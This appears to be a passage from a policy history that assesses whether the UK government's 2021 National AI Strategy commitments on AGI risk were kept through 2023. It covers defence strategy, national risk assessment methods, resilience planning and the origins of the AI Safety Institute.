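Ministers changed quickly in the second half of 2022. The Action Plan and the regulation paper came out 11 days after Boris Johnson announced that he would resign. By 6 September Dorries and Kwarteng had left the departments for which they had signed the strategy. The first item at the AI Council's meeting on 27 September was the new government's priorities. Officials stressed the new ministers' commitment to "driving growth and innovation" and mentioned a £500m fund for growing science and technology companies, which Kwarteng had announced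 the previous Friday as Chancellor. Four weeks later the prime minister and business secretary had changed again.

Ministerial turnover probably slowed the white paper, because a new minister has to learn the subject and may want to change unfinished policies. But it cannot explain the first delay, because the same two secretaries of state were in office throughout early 2022, when the white paper was due. Horizon scanning was also due then, if the command paper's deadline counts.

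Officials changed too. Sana Khareghani, who led the Office for AI when the strategy came out, is not on the AI Council's attendance lists for April or September 2022. Only two of the five officials listed in April were listed again in September. These are not complete staff lists, and some people may just have missed a meeting. Graham had also left Downing Street by then. Turnover matters because a promise with no named owner depends heavily on the people who remember why it was made.

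The white paper probably also delayed work that had no deadline, because the office was small. The deputy director who presented the regulation proposals to the Council in both months was responsible for digital regulation as well as AI. Officials had to consult regulators, explain the policy to each new set of ministers and read the responses to the July paper, which were due by 26 September. On 22 February 2023, Hall was still telling MPs to expect the white paper within a month.

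Funding is a less convincing excuse. In slides from early 2022, Rodden, the chief scientific adviser at DCMS, said the Action Plan would follow the Spending Review and include "the level of investment in AI". The published plan repeats the figure of £2.3bn invested by the government since 2014 and gives amounts for particular programmes, including £117m for doctoral centres. It has no overall budget for the strategy and no money for long-term risk.

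The amounts needed were small, though. The same plan includes £8.5m for research on AI ethics and regulation, which would have paid for 14 years of the AI monitoring that *Future Proof* had costed at £600,000 a year.

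## What defence, security and resilience planners did by the end of 2022

The National AI Strategy also gave work to the Ministry of Defence, the national security agencies and the officials who plan for emergencies. They had more practice than the Office for AI at thinking about disasters, but they did much of their work in secret, so less of it is on the public record.

### The Defence AI Strategy

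In September 2021 the UK government promised a defence AI strategy within three months. It published the strategy on 15 June 2022, almost six months late. Jeremy Quin, the defence procurement minister, told Parliament that it would help to "secure our military edge", according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 15th June 2022* (2022).

The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) has four aims. Three are about getting AI into the armed forces and building up the companies that supply it. The fourth is about influencing how AI develops around the world, and under it the ministry wrote that it must consider "extreme and even existential risks which may arise". This wording was blunter than the National AI Strategy's references to "extreme" and "catastrophic" risks, and it is the clearest public sign that a department outside the AI policy unit had taken up the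 subject.

The ministry did not explain what such a risk might be, though, and elsewhere it wrote that AI "is not itself a threat". The defence secretary, Ben Wallace, placed the danger "in the hands of our adversaries". One diagram ranks systems by how much they can do without a person. "General AI" appears only at the top, among systems that make independent decisions "within human-defined goals", a description that assumes alignment has already succeeded.

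The ministry was more specific about accidents in war. It warned that autonomous weapons might behave unexpectedly after a cyberattack, or because a country had lowered safety standards in its hurry to use them. If both sides' machines react faster than their commanders, a malfunction could lead to a battle before anyone works out what went wrong. The ministry wanted codes of conduct to reduce this danger, and talks with potential enemies as well as allies.

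The ministry's firmest promise was that people would keep political control of Britain's nuclear weapons at all times, and it encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. *Future Proof* had recommended that Britain keep AI out of nuclear command altogether. The ministry's commitment was weaker because it applies "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", so a prime minister could make the final decision while still depending on AI to warn of incoming missiles.

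### The ministry's advisers and new duties

The CDEI helped the Ministry of Defence write a set of ethical principles for AI, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes. The principles appear in the ministry's companion policy, *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), and cover human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. They guide how the armed forces and their suppliers adopt AI, and would not have applied to a company training a very capable model for civilian customers.

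The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted the ministry to recruit people who knew about AI safety, as well as people with technical AI skills. It also asked for an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence, which suggests it thought the existing advice did not cover the subject well enough.

The Ministry of Defence did create real duties:

- Every command and major organisation in defence had to respond formally to the strategy within six months, by 15 December 2022. Each then had to write an AI plan or add AI to its other plans.
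- The ministry's second most senior civil servant and the deputy head of the armed forces would own an implementation plan and review progress every year.
- The ministry would revise the strategy after two years.

The Ministry of Defence's AI duties were stronger than anything the Office for AI had, but they were mostly about adopting the technology. The ministry's immediate priorities were to organise its data, open a Defence AI Centre, put its responsible approach into practice and plan its technology programmes. No one had to report on existential risk, and the ministry said that AI in defence had "no single overall owner". It promised to help Patrick Vallance's Office for Science and Technology Strategy study AI's wider effects through war games and scenarios. The strategy did not require those exercises to consider AGI, though they could have.

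### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act, which came into force on 4 January 2022, also gave ministers a legal power they could use immediately. In 17 sensitive parts of the economy, including AI, a buyer must notify the government before taking a large stake in certain companies. Ministers can then approve the deal, attach conditions or block it. The Ministry of Defence listed the act, export controls and security checks on some foreign researchers as ways to protect British technology.

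If a company with links to a hostile state tried to buy 30% of a British start-up whose AI tracks people in video, the buyer would have to notify the government, and ministers could stop the sale. This power is a strong defence against misuse because it can keep a useful system away from people who would do harm with it.

The act does much less about non-aligned AI. Ministers can act when control of a company or technology changes, but they have no deal to examine if a British company trains a dangerous model under its existing owners. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, so the act gave ministers no say over what Britain's leading AI laboratory built next.

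### How the government ranked national dangers

The government's main tool for emergencies, from floods to terrorist attacks, was the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that it updated every two years. The 2019 edition contained about 130 risks. Each had a lead department responsible for planning, so a danger missing from the list might have had no one planning for it.

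The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) explains the method:

1. Each department looked for risks in its own policy area.
2. For each risk, it wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.
3. It scored the chance of that scenario happening in the next two years from one to five. Each extra point meant that the event was ten times as likely.
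4. It scored the impact from one to five, taking account of deaths, economic damage, lost services and other harm. Each extra point meant ten times as much damage.
5. The Cabinet Office arranged for experts to challenge the scenario and plotted the scores on a grid. Senior scientists and ministers then approved the assessment.

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team, defended the two-year limit, arguing that forecasts become less certain over longer periods. This is reasonable for floods, where planners need to know what could happen next winter.

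### Why AGI would score low or drop out

Non-aligned AGI would have been difficult even to propose, because neither BEIS nor DCMS was the obvious department to do it. Whichever department proposed it would then have had to write a scenario with no past cases to draw on, and would probably have concluded that nothing would happen within two years.

The scoring would have added to the problem. Toby Ord had estimated about a one in ten chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century. The table shows the probability his estimate implies for shorter periods starting at the end of 2021.

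| Period assessed | If the danger is the same every year | If there is no danger before 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.21%, or 1 in 475 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.53%, or 1 in 190 | 0 |
| 15 years | 1.6%, or 1 in 64 | 0.7%, or 1 in 144 |

AGI did not exist, and *Future Proof* had cited a median forecast of 2040 for human-level AI. An official could therefore have accepted Ord's estimate in full, expected the danger to begin in the 2030s, and correctly entered a likelihood of almost zero in the assessment. If the danger had been the same every year, AGI would easily have passed the 1-in-20,000 threshold used in the public version.

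A very high impact score could not have made up for this, because the scale stopped at five. If the top band began at 10,000 deaths, a disaster that killed everyone in Britain, about 67 million people, would be 6,700 times worse than one that killed 10,000. It would score nearly four points more on a scale without a limit, but both would score five on the actual scale.

### The Lords report and the government's reply

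The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning published its report on 3 December 2021, after hearing from 85 witnesses. Vallance said in his evidence, "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." The committee, whose members included Lord Rees and Lord Clement-Jones, concluded that the NSRA was biased against unlikely but very damaging events and handled long-term risks badly.

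The committee had used AI as one of its case studies when it took evidence, but AI was not prominent in the report. None of the report's 11 boxed features is about AI, while climate change, space weather and a damaged reservoir each have one.

The committee's general proposals would still have made AGI much harder to overlook. It wanted the NSRA to cover five years, with a separate 15-year assessment for long-term, unlikely and especially serious risks, and more frequent reviews of fast-changing risks. It also recommended sorting risks using the German risk researcher Ortwin Renn's system. Renn's "Pandora's box" category covers dangers of uncertain likelihood and impact that would cause wide-ranging, irreversible damage, which describes non-aligned AGI well. A 15-year assessment would have stopped in 2036, before the median forecast for human-level AI, but as the table shows, it would at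 least have given the risk a score above zero.

Vallance's new strategy office in the Cabinet Office was going to look out for emerging technologies, but the committee also noticed that there were no plans to use its findings in the NSRA, which another part of the department produced. If the strategy office's staff had spotted a worrying advance in AI, the people ranking national risks might not have heard about it from them.

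Ministers replied on 17 March 2022 in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), accepting many of the recommendations and rejecting two. They had already set up a new sub-committee of the National Security Council to oversee resilience. They put off deciding on a Chief Risk Officer, which Ord had also wanted, until a review of crisis planning and the Covid inquiry had reported. They also announced a study of how long-term trends such as population ageing, climate change and digital technology might create new risks. Their answers on horizon scanning and on who should be accountable for risks do not mention AI, although the government had said only six months earlier that it took AGI seriously.

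### From a resilience strategy to a framework

The government had said in the National AI Strategy that it would review its approach to emerging technologies as part of a new National Resilience Strategy. The Cabinet Office had asked for evidence on the resilience strategy in July 2021. Its consultation paper suggested that some existential risks were so "statistically unlikely" that planning for them might not be practicable. The Cabinet Office expected bodies such as the Cambridge and Oxford centres to monitor these risks instead.

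Researchers at the Cambridge centre disagreed in *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), a submission dated 27 September 2021, five days after the AI strategy came out. They pointed out that the American and European space agencies plan for a large asteroid strike, although the chance of one this century is perhaps one in a million. Other dangers are far more likely, and the researchers cited a model that put the yearly chance of nuclear war as high as 1.17%. They also asked what sort of monitoring the government expected from them, and what it would do if they reported that a risk had suddenly grown. The last question matters because a warning is of little use if no official has to act on it.

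Maas and colleagues wanted the government to measure AI progress continuously, because consulting experts occasionally was too slow. They also wanted the companies behind AI in power grids and other vital services to be able to prove their safety claims, for example through outside audits. They praised the AI strategy for mentioning the resilience strategy and offered to help connect the two.

The planned strategy became the Resilience Framework, which the UK Government published in December 2022. Earlier that year, officials had revised the NSRA to look further ahead, use several scenarios for some risks and invite more outside challenge. They also decided to treat acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, separately from chronic ones, such as organised crime. A new Resilience Directorate would look at long-term problems, including those caused by "rapid technological change". The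 government listed specific plans on climate, energy, supply chains and cyber security that the framework would bring together, but did not include the National AI Strategy.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called the framework "a promising step" but thought more was needed. On 12 January 2023, peers pressed the government about its timescale. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Neville-Rolfe accepted that "the main focus is on the next five years". She also named AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change.

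This put AI on the government's list of long-term risks, but the category suits AGI badly. A later update to the UK Government's *Resilience to long term trends and transitions to 2050* (2022) defined chronic risks as challenges that "gradually erode" the economy, society or national security. That fits job losses or a slow spread of disinformation. A non-aligned AGI might cause no visible harm for years and then do enormous damage very quickly, so it could fit neither the chronic list nor, because it is too distant, the acute one. The new process was also slow. Officials were still working on it in February 2024, and the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, did not come out until 2025.

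### Whether AI became a top-level security issue

The government had promised to consider AI, both narrow and more general, as a top-level security issue. Public evidence suggests that it did so for AI as a whole. The Ministry of Defence wanted AI to be one of its top priorities, ministers could block foreign purchases of AI companies, and a Cabinet Office minister compared AI with climate change. But most of this was about falling behind other countries or keeping technology from hostile ones. There is little public evidence that it did so for AGI in particular, beyond the defence strategy's remark about existential risks.

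Planners may have done more in private. The National Security Council does not publish its agendas or minutes, so outsiders cannot tell whether ministers discussed AGI there. Nor can they tell whether the intelligence agencies assessed it, or whether the 2022 edition of the NSRA included an AI scenario. The head of a group of public bodies that reviewed the NSRA's natural hazards told the Lords that even some of those bodies lacked the clearance to read all of it.

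Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how an attack could succeed would help an attacker. The committee thought much of the rest was unnecessary. Its members had seen the less secret of the NSRA's two versions in June 2021 but could not reveal what was in it. Clement-Jones, a member, told the Lords in the January 2023 debate that they had found risk assessment and planning "inadequate" for long-term dangers, giving climate change and AGI as examples. He may not have seen the more secret version or the 2022 revision, so his verdict applies best to the system as it stood when the government made its promises on AGI.

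## Whether the 2021 commitment was serious

By the end of 2022 the government had made little visible progress on its promises about long-term AI risk. This doesn't settle whether the promises were sincere, because governments also break promises they meant to keep. The AGI passages in the National AI Strategy can be read in three main ways, and each implies different actions by officials afterwards.

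### Signal, foundation or weak institutions

On a sceptical reading, the passages on AGI were a signal with little behind them. They pleased researchers in Oxford and Cambridge and made Britain look far-sighted, but ministers attached no money to the promises, left most of them without a named owner, and did not mention AGI in the Action Plan ten months later. Their wider policy also gave priority to innovation. *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, an academic assessment, argues that central government's growing emphasis on innovation through weaker checks would undermine British AI governance, with a particularly high risk for general-purpose systems.

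A kinder reading is that the passages made later policy easier. After 2021, an official who raised AGI could quote a command paper instead of first having to persuade colleagues that it was not science fiction. Britain set up the world's first AI safety institute less than a year after ChatGPT came out, perhaps because the government had already accepted some responsibility for the risk.

The people behind the passages may also have been sincere but had to give the work to institutions too weak to do it. The Office for AI could not make other departments cooperate, and it also had a white paper to write. Logan Graham, the passages' most likely sponsor in Downing Street, left in July 2022. The work had no deadline, so it needed someone powerful to protect it from more urgent business, and there is no sign that anyone had that job.

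Ministers decided how weak those institutions were, and any government that cared could have afforded the small team that Toby Ord proposed for tracking AI progress. But the drafters could have been sincere even if the ministers who approved their text were indifferent. An adviser or official who believed in the danger might have been able to add a page to a strategy but not to get money from the Treasury.

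### What later reviewers thought

In a June 2023 report for Tony Blair and William Hague, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wrote that "existing institutional approaches to AI are not working". They wanted the government to dissolve the AI Council and take more advice from leading technology companies. The government closed the council in July.

They were more hopeful about the Office for AI. They thought it "should be well placed" to prepare the government for sudden advances, but only if it had units dedicated to the task, so that long-term work did not lose out to other priorities. The office would run scenario exercises with every department and regularly poll a panel of outside experts. The government had already asked it to do similar work in 2021, coordinating the assessment of long-term risk. That they had to propose this again suggests the office was not doing much of it.

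The same authors wrote that the government's most recent AI strategy made "little to no mention of AGI". This is unfair to the 2021 strategy, which discusses AGI in two places, but would be accurate about the 2022 Action Plan. One of the four authors, James Phillips, worked in No 10 at the same time as Graham. He may not have written that sentence, but if the 2021 passages had guided much work in Downing Street, he would probably have known about them and corrected the sentence.

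Macon-Cooney and colleagues also claimed that the government's advisory channels missed large language models until ChatGPT made headlines. That is too strong, since DCMS had named three such models in July 2022, though it had not anticipated how quickly they would improve. Their better point was that government foresight about AI was "mostly ad hoc", and that its influence often depended on the outlook of senior decision-makers. This fits the AGI passages well, if those passages did depend on one adviser.

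Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view that August in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, written for the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. They judged Britain "inadequately resilient" to AI risks. They thought one barrier to progress was a lack of long-term governance functions that followed technical advances in AI. They wanted a rigorous way to measure the global pace of AI development, and suggested that the government could start by registering who was training the most advanced language models.

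The government had promised more precise and timely monitoring two years earlier, and a list of the main developers would have been an obvious first step. But Janjeva and colleagues were describing obstacles to managing AI risk in general, not assessing the 2021 promises. Two of the five authors, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, had also pressed the government for better monitoring or horizon scanning in 2021, so they were not neutral judges of whether it had done enough.

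In their 2025 history, Ritchie and colleagues credit the strategy with leading to more detailed policy papers, such as the CDEI's assurance roadmap, but they do not trace the safety institute to it. They attribute the government's change of direction in 2023 mainly to ChatGPT, public warnings from AI researchers and Rishi Sunak's contacts with AI companies. Markus Anderljung, a co-author, had also co-written the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, so he was well placed to notice if the 2021 commitment had led to the institute. However, all three groups wrote after ChatGPT's release, when it was much easier to see what the government should have been watching.

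### What carried over into 2023

If the 2021 commitment was a basis for later work, someone in 2023 should have drawn on something that came out of it, such as a document, a team, a budget or a person.

Perhaps the best evidence that the 2021 commitment was serious is the UK government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation. It proposed a central function to monitor AI risks, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", which was more explicit than anything in the 2021 strategy. The Office for AI, which had been responsible for assessing long-term risk since 2021, published the white paper jointly with the new science department. The risk function would keep a register of AI risks, employ computer scientists and look for dangers that no regulator covered. A separate horizon-scanning function would help it spot new risks.

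The government kept at least part of its 2021 commitment. On 19 September 2023, almost two years after the strategy was published, the science secretary told Parliament that her department had "now established" the risk function, according to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). She presented it as a result of the white paper and did not mention the 2021 promises.

This is evidence of continuity, but it has two weaknesses. The white paper came out four months after ChatGPT, so officials may have added AGI because of the new public interest. And the July 2022 paper on regulation, which came between the two documents, did not mention AGI and directed regulators away from "hypothetical" risks. If the Office for AI had been steadily developing the 2021 commitment, AGI would probably have appeared in that paper too.

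The government also kept AI on its list of long-term dangers, continuing its resilience planning from 2022. The Institute for Government notes that the August 2023 National Risk Register cited AI as a chronic risk.

There is less evidence of a team. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the safety institute, worked closely with 10DS to get computing infrastructure for its researchers, according to its first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The help was useful, but 10DS was older than the AI strategy, so the strategy did not create it.

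No budget appears to have carried over. The government gave the taskforce £100m in 2023, at first mostly for growth. Ritchie and colleagues quote its first description of the taskforce, which was about "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of safe and reliable AI models. Ministers turned the taskforce towards safety a few months later.

Several people provide links to the earlier period, but none is known to have been working on the AGI commitment inside government.

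| Person | Position by 2021 | Role from 2023 | Link to the 2021 commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford researcher with a government-funded Turing fellowship | Research director of the taskforce | Indirect: the fellowships came from the 2018 Sector Deal |
| Jade Leung | Co-author of the AI chapter of *Future Proof* | Joined the taskforce or institute in October 2023, later its chief technology officer | Through the outside researchers whose ideas probably influenced the strategy |
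| Henry de Zoete | Non-executive member of the Cabinet Office board | Prime Minister's AI adviser, who led the creation of the institute | No known part in the strategy |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Not known to have worked in government | The science secretary's AI policy adviser from April 2023 | None known |

The AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced Leung's appointment as chief technology officer, three years after *Future Proof* came out. Her appointment shows that the network of existential-risk researchers lasted, but they had been making their case before the strategy and would probably have continued without it. The source for de Zoete's role is the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

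Rajkumar's position is the strongest evidence against continuity. In 2021 the government promised to evaluate its technical expertise. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, when the investor Ian Hogarth arrived to chair it in June 2023, the science department had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI. This was Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join two months earlier.

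Hogarth had reason to stress how little he inherited, because it made his own progress look better. His count also leaves out officials who understood AI policy but had not done research, and any specialists in the intelligence agencies. But his count was a specific claim in an official report, and the department had taken over the Office for AI.

The taskforce then hired quickly. Computer Weekly reported that by September its researchers had over 50 years of combined experience, and that some had worked at DeepMind or at American AI safety organisations. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from Sunak's private office. This suggests the government could have recruited a few specialists earlier if a prime minister had wanted them, though it would have been harder in 2021, when far fewer people thought government work on advanced AI was urgent.

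### Sunak's account

Sunak's own account starts in 2023 rather than with the 2021 strategy. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute originated in a meeting that year in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating, and that the pace "was surprising even to them".

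The May 2023 meeting cannot have been the origin of the institute, because the government had already created the taskforce in April, according to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. Ministers described the institute that November as the same taskforce on "a permanent footing", in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The meeting may well have changed the taskforce's purpose, because the government appointed Hogarth and moved the taskforce towards safety in June.

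Sunak's account still counts against the view that the 2021 commitment laid the foundation for later policy. He was Chancellor during the October 2021 Spending Review, and the Action Plan that followed it had no money for long-term risk. Less than two years later, as Prime Minister, he backed a £100m taskforce. The commitment was already in place both times, so it probably wasn't what changed his mind.

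Matt Clifford, who helped design the taskforce in spring 2023, told TIME that governments had no protocols for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic until that year. He did not include DeepMind, whose co-founder had advised the Office for AI since 2018. In its 2021 strategy the government had promised to work with leading researchers on catastrophic risks, and many of them worked at these companies. It came close to keeping this promise, two years late, with the taskforce's advisory board, which by September 2023 included the director of GCHQ, the Deputy National Security Adviser and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

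In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that "we were surprised by rapid and unexpected progress" in AI. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise", roughly the purpose of the horizon scanning promised in 2021. The government's surprise doesn't prove that nobody had been monitoring AI, since Sunak said the companies were surprised too, but a monitoring team would at least have been talking to those companies.

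Donelan also quoted the codebreaker I. J. Good's remark that it is sometimes worthwhile "to take science fiction seriously". Her predecessors had made almost the same argument about AGI in 2021, but she did not mention it. She may have had no reason to cite an old strategy in a short foreword. But if the officials who planned the institute had relied on work from 2021, someone would probably have wanted to take credit for it.

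### Findings that would separate the readings

The public evidence best fits the weak-institutions reading for the people who drafted the passages, and the signalling reading for the ministers who approved them. The commitment plausibly laid a foundation for the central risk function, but the case that it did so for the safety institute is weak. Unpublished records could change these conclusions.

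| Possible finding | Reading it would support |
|---|---|
| Officials asked for money for long-term AI risk in the 2021 Spending Review, and the Treasury or their own ministers refused | Weak institutions |
| The Office for AI asked other departments to help with the assessment, and they did not | Weak institutions |
| Officials made no such requests, and nobody in the office had the work in their job description | Signal |
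| A draft of the white paper mentioned existential risk from AGI before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 | Foundation |
| The people who designed the taskforce used an earlier government assessment of AGI | Foundation |

A secret assessment by the intelligence agencies would count against the signal reading, but it would support the foundation reading only if the people making decisions in 2023 had seen it. The Spending Review papers would probably be the most useful evidence, because officials who are serious about a promise usually seek money for it. Rajkumar could also say what work on AGI, if any, he found when he joined the science department in April 2023.
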